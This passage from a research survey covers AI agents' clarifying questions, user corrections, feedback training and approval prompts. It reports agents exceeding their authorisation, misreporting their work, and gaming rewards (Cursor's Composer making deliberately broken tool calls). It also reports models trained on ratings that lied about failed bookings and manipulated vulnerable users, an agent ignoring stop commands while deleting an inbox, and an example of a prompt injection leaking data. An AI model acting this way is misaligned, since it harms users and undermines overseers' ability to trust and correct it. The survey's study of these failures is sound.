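| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
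| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. A user would probably notice unfinished work but could more easily miss a broken constraint, because the report looks right and the user would have to check a log to find that the agent opened a file it should have left alone.

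Two features of the test make these figures hard to read as a measure of judgement. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so an agent that sensibly stopped to find out what the user wanted was counted as failing to complete the task. This affects the goal results most. Huang and colleagues also scored agents against constraints they had never disclosed, and gave the agents tools that could violate those constraints. The 4.7% therefore shows that agents seldom respect an undisclosed limit by luck, not that they disobey. With full information, they complied 98.7% of the time. A careful employee might have guessed some of the limits, such as not opening a store of passwords, but probably not all of them.

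The estimates in the last column partly correct for the missing replies. Whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average on the fully specified task. This is generous, because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as though it had known from the start. Even so, the estimated gains are small when a constraint is missing, which suggests that agents asked anything in only about one in twenty of those runs. An agent with a clear job and a working tool lacks the obvious reason to stop that an agent has when it doesn't know what to produce.

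How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With a harness called NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. Developers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining its model. These counts include requests for permission, which can make up a large share of an agent's questions. In *DelegationBench* (2026), 120 of the 227 runs that ended in a question ended in a request for permission.

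### Gaps that appear during the work

In AM-Bench, agents that asked received no help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI gave agents someone to ask in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks in programming and database queries and hid three to five necessary details in each by omitting them, wording them ambiguously or giving contradictory instructions. For example, a request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without saying how short a quick one is.

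An agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that had the list of missing details. If the agent asked about one of these details, the colleague provided it. Otherwise, the colleague replied only that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking.

Many of the gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. In one test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

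To measure the quality of the questions, Trinh and colleagues used a score called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks five questions about a task with four gaps, and three of the questions are relevant and resolve three of the gaps. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its Ask-F1 is 0.67. The task still fails, because a correct solution needs all four answers. Asking more questions raises recall but can sharply lower precision. If an agent asked 50 questions, and only four were relevant and resolved four of five gaps, it would have an Ask-F1 below 0.15.

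The researchers tested leading models from early 2026 and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given every detail and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On programming tasks, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Those lower scores were still the best of any model that had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on programming tasks.

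The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex asked few questions and built on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem without acting on it. In 45% of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Every model scored lower on programming than on databases, perhaps because general engineering habits supply a plausible guess for almost any missing detail.

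Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. The scores appear to be the percentage of the 300 tasks each model solved. The rise is recent, since Muse Wonder was the only model above 67 in late October, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*.

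The leaderboard and the paper are not strictly comparable, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but averaged about 24% in the paper. But GPT-5.4 scores close to 9% in both, and in the paper it could solve about 77% of the tasks when it had all the details. Most of the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra therefore probably comes from noticing missing details and using the user's answers, rather than from better programming.

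The test is still easier than ordinary work. Its instructions mention the colleague and direct the agent to ask when it can't resolve something. The colleague replies at once, and every gap has one exact answer. The percentage of tasks solved also doesn't reflect how many questions the agent needed.

### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They began with a simple limit on its value:

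value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have saved 60 minutes at the start, and a quarter of the actions already depend on it, it can now save at most 45 minutes. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

Researchers at the accounting firm PwC used 84 underspecified tasks from three existing benchmarks. They prevented the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. This let them measure how much an answer helps, regardless of whether the agent would have noticed that it needed one.

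On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use online tools, answers about the goal were almost no help when they came late. Agents that got the answer after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, almost as often as agents that had it from the start. That rate fell to 50% when the answer came after 30% of the work and to 39% after 70%. Agents that never got the answer succeeded on 40% of tasks. Answers about which inputs to use lost their usefulness more gradually.

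Late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming tasks. An answer about the goal raised success from 46% to 86% when it came early and to 71% when it came 90% of the way through the work. Answers at 70% and 90% beat no answer for every kind of missing information on these tasks, although Gulati and colleagues warn in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Code is usually easy to revise, which may explain why late answers helped here. The results for goals come from only 18 combinations of task and model for MCP-Atlas and 21 for SWE-Bench Pro. The third benchmark was too hard to show much, since agents solved at most 29% of its tasks even with full information.

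When the researchers let agents decide for themselves whether to ask the user questions, few asked early. They ran 100 sessions with each of three models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average first doing so 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average first doing so 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent selling a car can combine these findings with those from HiL-Bench. It should ask early whether the owner cares more about speed or money, because the whole sale depends on the answer. It can't ask at the start about a problem that a mechanic finds later, but it should ask about it before agreeing a price with a buyer, because that step is hard to reverse.

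### Breaking a vague aim into small choices

When an agent asks "What are your initial ideas?", the user still has to work out what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a vague aim into small decisions for the user to make. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge well unaided, and this system provides that help before the work is done.

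Someone might ask for a website for smart lighting products. The system divides the request into a tree, with branches for the site's main functions, its business rules, its design and so on. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system records each preference and revises the rest of the tree. When no branches remain, it writes a requirements document for a programmer or a coding agent to follow.

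In one case, a user decided that guests could use every function of a site as long as their uploads were marked, and the next part of the tree changed from managing guests to managing the marks. In another, the user didn't know which of three procedures for checking reviews to choose, so the system asked whether the site should be relaxed or strict about content. People can often answer that kind of question without knowing how websites work.

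Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 website projects. A language model played a non-expert user with a complete set of requirements, and an AI grader measured the share of those requirements that the final document met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the share rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4% with the tree, a relative gain of 54%, which is the paper's headline figure. The ordinary conversation was a weak comparison, since Google's coding tool scored 46.4% without asking any questions. The tree's relative gain over that tool was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored 61.8% and a coding tool without questions scored 59.7%. With GPT-5, the share rose from about 50% after a conversation to 67% with the tree.

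Closed questions alone accounted for a small part of the improvement. In a test with GPT-5 on requirements for the site's main functions, switching to them raised the score from 57.6% to 62.3%. Updating the tree after each answer raised it further, to 74.0% when a small model managed the tree and 76.4% when GPT-5 did.

The benefit was smaller when people judged the finished websites. An AI grader found an improvement of 32 percentage points over a system that asked nothing. Human judges found an improvement of 7 points, though they scored only the sites that ran successfully. The researchers also tested the system with only one real user, on ten projects, so it is still unclear how many small choices ordinary users would be willing to make.

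The system may also build on a misunderstanding, because each answer shapes later questions. It may add things the user didn't choose, too. In one example, the user picked Alipay as the preferred payment method, and the final document listed five methods. Zhou and colleagues present this as combining a user's preference with expert knowledge, but a shop owner who wanted only Alipay would have to spot the other four.

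### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask the user for clarification. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail earns the same reward for finishing the task as one that asks. Graders can also prefer a confident assumption to a question, as they did in RubricBench when a user asked about savings without giving an interest rate.

Dong and colleagues note that several research groups have instead used variants of direct preference optimisation to encourage models to ask for clarification. They add that reinforcement learning for this purpose often needs a simulated setting built for the task. HiL-Bench provides one, because its designers know which details are missing. Trinh and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one.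 At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The agent that asked five questions and found three of the four gaps would receive 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45.

These values encourage the model to ask. Leaving aside the final reward, a new question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. A developer whose users disliked interruptions would want a larger penalty. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something general about recognising gaps.

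Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the missing details, so Zhou and colleagues tried a reward that needs only the user's replies. It is the negative of the share of replies that were "don't care". If a user gave that reply to two of eight questions, the reward would be −0.25. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on two of the five parts of the requirements document, again with simulated users.

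The share of requirements met rose from 52.7% to 53.6% with this reward, and to 55.9% when the researchers added rewards based on the user's full requirements. Conversations also became shorter during training. On the three parts of the document that the model had not practised, the average score fell from 50.0% to 48.7% with the users' replies alone and rose to 51.8% with both kinds of reward. In a second test, where GPT-5 managed the tree and wrote the document, both versions improved on those parts. A low rate of "don't care" replies is only a proxy for useful questions, because an agent could also achieve it by asking about things that every user cares about and has already mentioned.

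## User corrections and what models learn from them

Agents seldom ask for clarification, so users mostly steer them by objecting to what they do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while developers interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts.

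User corrections differ in how much information they give an agent. Suppose an owner asks an agent to sell a car for at least $5,000, and the agent drafts a reply accepting $4,800. If the owner interrupts the agent or rejects the draft, the agent learns that something is wrong but not what. Restating the limit identifies the mistake. Rewriting the reply gives the agent an example of a good one, but not the reason for the change. Adding a rule, such as "show me every offer before you answer it", also covers future offers. If the agent has already sent the reply, the owner has to try to reverse it, and the buyer may not agree.

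Users can object often even when the work is going well. An AI grader rated 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and the most common kind of user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects details. Developers also reject work without saying anything. Where agents contributed code, 59.4% of it survived into the version the developer saved, and the developer left out most of the rest.

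Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an agent steerable if it responds to interventions as the user meant. They propose a measure:

steerability = average similarity between what the agent does after an intervention and what the user intended it to do

An agent would score poorly on this measure if its owner told it to hold out for $5,000 and it stopped replying to buyers. Scoring requires a record of what the user intended, which ordinary logs rarely contain. Researchers who study real sessions have mostly looked at complaints instead.

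### What developers object to

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Some sessions were chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The researchers looked for breakdowns that were visible because the developer objected.

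GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since a complaint in turn 8 may refer to an instruction in turn 3, and recorded every breakdown with quotations. It flagged too much, sometimes including behaviour that the developer had accepted or attributing problems to the agent that the log didn't show. A second pass checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

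GPT-5.4 then labelled the form each episode took. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
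| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Announced that an upload had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Broke a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | Blamed a cache for a fault in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Changed code when the developer had only asked a question |
| Ran a command or tool wrongly | 2.87% | Used the wrong file path |

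More clarifying questions would prevent only some of these failures. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important, so a question might have helped. But GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the broken constraints to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Its cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time, so these two figures are rougher than those in the table.

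In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Some of the remaining problems may also have been fixed, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked. The share that needed a correction partly reflects the method, which included an episode only if a developer objected and so left out mistakes that agents caught before anyone complained.

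The same rule excludes problems that developers fixed silently, which probably makes faulty code look rarer than it is. The sessions are also public and come from early adopters who chose to share their logs. The measured rate of agent failures depends heavily on what researchers count. Tang and colleagues found about one episode per 20 user turns in command-line sessions, the kind SWE-chat collects, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback on nearly half of prompts in SWE-chat itself. Baumann and colleagues counted every prompt that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, whereas one episode in Tang and colleagues' count can include several complaints about the same breakdown.

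Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, but a growing share involved broken constraints or misreported work. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following constraints or reporting honestly, because working code is easier to measure.

### Failures that users forget or never notice

Some failures are missing from session logs because nobody complains about them at the time. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling tasks in ways users hadn't expected. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%) and misreporting what the agent had done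 (10.3%).

Broken instructions and false reports are prominent in both studies, but their trends are harder to reconcile. On Reddit, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% over about 18 months, while broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes in the coding logs. The two studies use different categories, and the Reddit figures are a weak guide to how often problems occur because people choose what to post about.

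Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure, and only 36 described a specific one. They then showed each participant written scenarios for five of the failure categories. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered or apologised too much, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the categories, the ranking by Reddit reports had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by participants' experience.

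Participants also considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Only one of 14 reported an agent exposing private information, but an agent can do that without the user finding out. Each category had at most 17 raters, so the individual rates are imprecise. Still, a developer who learns only from complaints will tend to hear less about some of the most serious failures than about milder ones.

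### How a correction outlasts the session

During a session, a correction stays in the context, the text the model receives at each step, but it can still stop having an effect. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of episodes to agents losing track of earlier context, for example by returning to a visual style the developer had already replaced.

The next session starts without the correction unless someone has saved it. A user can put it in an instruction file that the harness loads every session, or the harness can keep a memory of the user's preferences. In the coding logs, the probability that a session contained a breakdown was 0.519 if the previous session in the project had one and 0.336 if it did not. Corrections lost between sessions may explain part of this difference, but some projects are harder and some developers complain more.

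An agent that remembers a correction can also apply it too broadly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarise individual users' preferences from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice. If someone selling a car says "keep it short" about a message to a buyer, an agent that saves this as a general rule may also cut the service history from the advertisement. A useful memory has to record both the preference and where it applies.

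A correction saved in a file or a memory usually affects one user or project. Training on the correction changes the model itself, so it can affect everyone who uses the model.

### Training on accepted work

Users can give feedback explicitly, such as with a rating or a written complaint, or implicitly, such as by keeping or deleting a piece of code. Implicit feedback is plentiful because it takes users no extra effort.

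The code editor Cursor trains on it continually. Its Tab feature suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

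0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones.

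Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that in a ten-day test at the shopping site Taobao, daily training on clicks raised the click rate on the site's suggested searches.

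Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after its monitoring showed the drop in edits.

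### Training on edits and complaints

A user's edit contains more information than a click because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to train a model on edits. Developers can train it to imitate the edited version, or they can treat that version as preferred to the original, as though a labeler had compared the two.

A user's edit may depend on something the model couldn't have known. If an agent drafts a car advertisement and the owner adds "new tyres in March", which nobody had told the agent, training on that edit may teach it to claim that other cars have new tyres when it has no evidence that they do. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that an AI product drafted from medical appointments, and estimates that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least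 one addition or change that the model's input didn't support.

The team needed data it could share to test the effect on training, so it had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match clinicians' summaries for the same patients. Three small models trained on all the edits covered more of what the clinicians had included, but made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

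Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 find the edits that the patient's earlier notes didn't support, undid them and trained the models again. This kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In 80% of cases, the original model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the original in 90% of cases. Real clinicians' edits may be messier than these simulated ones.

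Written complaints are harder to find and sort. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. In the same collection, Jin and colleagues classified 26.51% of all user messages, or about 36% of those after the first message, as new attempts with feedback. They also counted messages that only refined or clarified the request. Both studies found very little praise, so a model trained on follow-ups learns mainly from dissatisfaction.

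Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn a complaint into a training signal without a separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The method shows the model this objection and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of its original answer:

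signal = log P(piece | conversation and objection) − log P(piece | conversation)

If the probability of the extra words falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes those words less likely. The "YES" keeps a high probability, so training changes it little, whereas a single rating would have applied to the whole answer.

The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test in which an AI grader compares responses. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on the second test but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. The gains are modest, but the users in those conversations were responding to other models, not the ones being trained.

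Jin and colleagues, at Meta, have the model rewrite its answer in response to a user's complaint, then train it to prefer the rewrite. They discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, since following a complaint can make an answer worse. In a test with simulated users who only pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

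### Learning to please or manipulate the people who rate

Someone who rates an assistant's replies may also depend on its advice, and the assistant may have a lot of information about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can affect a model's use of that information. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, including people seeking help with personal problems and travellers trying to book a ticket.

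In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to react badly when told of an error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, some users rewarded the model for supporting harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

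The obvious remedies worked only partly. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies in the booking setting stopped, but the trained model began talking users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, yet it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

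Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. Later evidence from real users shows milder forms of the same problem. OpenAI believed users' ratings had probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant to earn the heart reactions that users can leave on a message. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant.

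In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so this was roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. But the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone also became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The model trained to earn hearts from users also started saying goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the share of the model's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, lost only 4% in helpfulness, and didn't repeatedly say goodbye.

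Users may also mark down correct replies. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate reward for safety. *WildReward* also found written complaints about correct refusals. Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from people who could only rate replies was enough to make a model spread false information to others.

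The goodbyes were easy to find because they appeared across many conversations. But harm confined to 2% of users would hardly change the average result of an A/B test, and those users might be the most satisfied. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the training conversations, which outsiders usually can't see.

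## Permissions, approvals and the limits of delegated authority

A correction may come too late to reverse what an agent has done, so users and developers also set limits in advance on what it may do.

### Ability, access and authority

An agent selling a car may be able to write a message accepting an offer, and its harness may let it send that message from the owner's email account, even if the owner hasn't authorised it to accept offers. In ordinary software, an administrator sets exact permissions and the program refuses everything else. An agent usually gets its authority from a sentence or two of plain language, but its harness may give it access to far more than those sentences cover.

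Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authority. They expanded 44 real cases into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task has an "authorization contract" consisting of the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and let it consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix, but it also posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, which the user had not authorised.

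The test software did not block unauthorised actions, because the researchers wanted to see whether agents would hold back by themselves. Agents could finish every task without taking any unauthorised actions. Four models attempted each task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, and 19.2% of the 6,864 runs contained an unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate was also 19.1% among runs that completed the task.

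Agents may overstep much less often on ordinary tasks than in this study, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and gave each one a feature that might lead an agent to go too far. But they counted only the actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed other oversteps.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when an attacker had planted text to mislead them (17.6%). Whether the action would cause direct harm made no clear difference to how often this happened. A safety test that checks only for harm would therefore miss many cases in which an agent exceeded its authority.

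Agents could ask a simulated user for guidance, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The odds were still about 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask, and a task with an obvious limit might lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do.

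### An instruction that the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was deleting her email (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Fortune). Yue was using OpenClaw, the software from the gym-booking case. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

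This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so the harness compressed the earlier conversation and lost Yue's instruction to wait. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

OpenClaw had access to the inbox, and only an instruction in the chat required it to wait. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the harness from those that exist only as instructions. If the harness had blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button, it wouldn't have mattered whether the model remembered the instruction.

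Commenters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", contained other words, which may be why they didn't trigger it. Users in a panic can easily get an emergency command wrong if it depends on exact wording.

### Approving each action

A harness can make an agent wait for permission by showing an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one action in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

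To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

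Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it used these results to justify making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose database is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. To match the check, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so the check is probably better than a typical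 user at stopping obvious dangers.

The evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users had chosen their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

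Many people turn off permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with no permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, someone who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the file contains.

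### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt can describe an action exactly and still omit what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's limit.

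The team designed an approval prompt that includes each file's history. The software records which files the agent used to make each new one and treats the new file as if it may contain anything from them. Above the approval buttons, the prompt shows in plain words what this means, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

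| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The log and the consequence prompt contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. Careful review also takes time, and at 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 actions would take almost two hours.

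With the short description, these volunteers still refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. But reviewing requests was their only job, and half of the requests were unsafe. A developer who sees hundreds of harmless prompts for every dangerous one has much less reason to stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a limited resource that an agent has to use well. Deciding where to use it is difficult because people disagree about risk. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

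### Approving a plan

Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual actions but 39% of proposed plans. A plan describes the job in terms the user cares about, and the user can change it before the agent does any work. The higher refusal rate suggests that users read plans more carefully than commands, so a plan is a good place to correct a misunderstanding that the agent didn't ask about. It doesn't show that users are good at finding dangers in plans, since they may refuse a safe plan that would produce the wrong thing.

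The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also worked out plans with their agents. In addition, they set limits in advance, monitored the work and reviewed it afterwards. They had good reason to do more than approve a plan, because an agent may improvise when it meets a problem the plan doesn't cover. Unless the harness compares the agent's later actions with the approved plan, nothing makes the agent follow it.

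### How an automatic check judges consent

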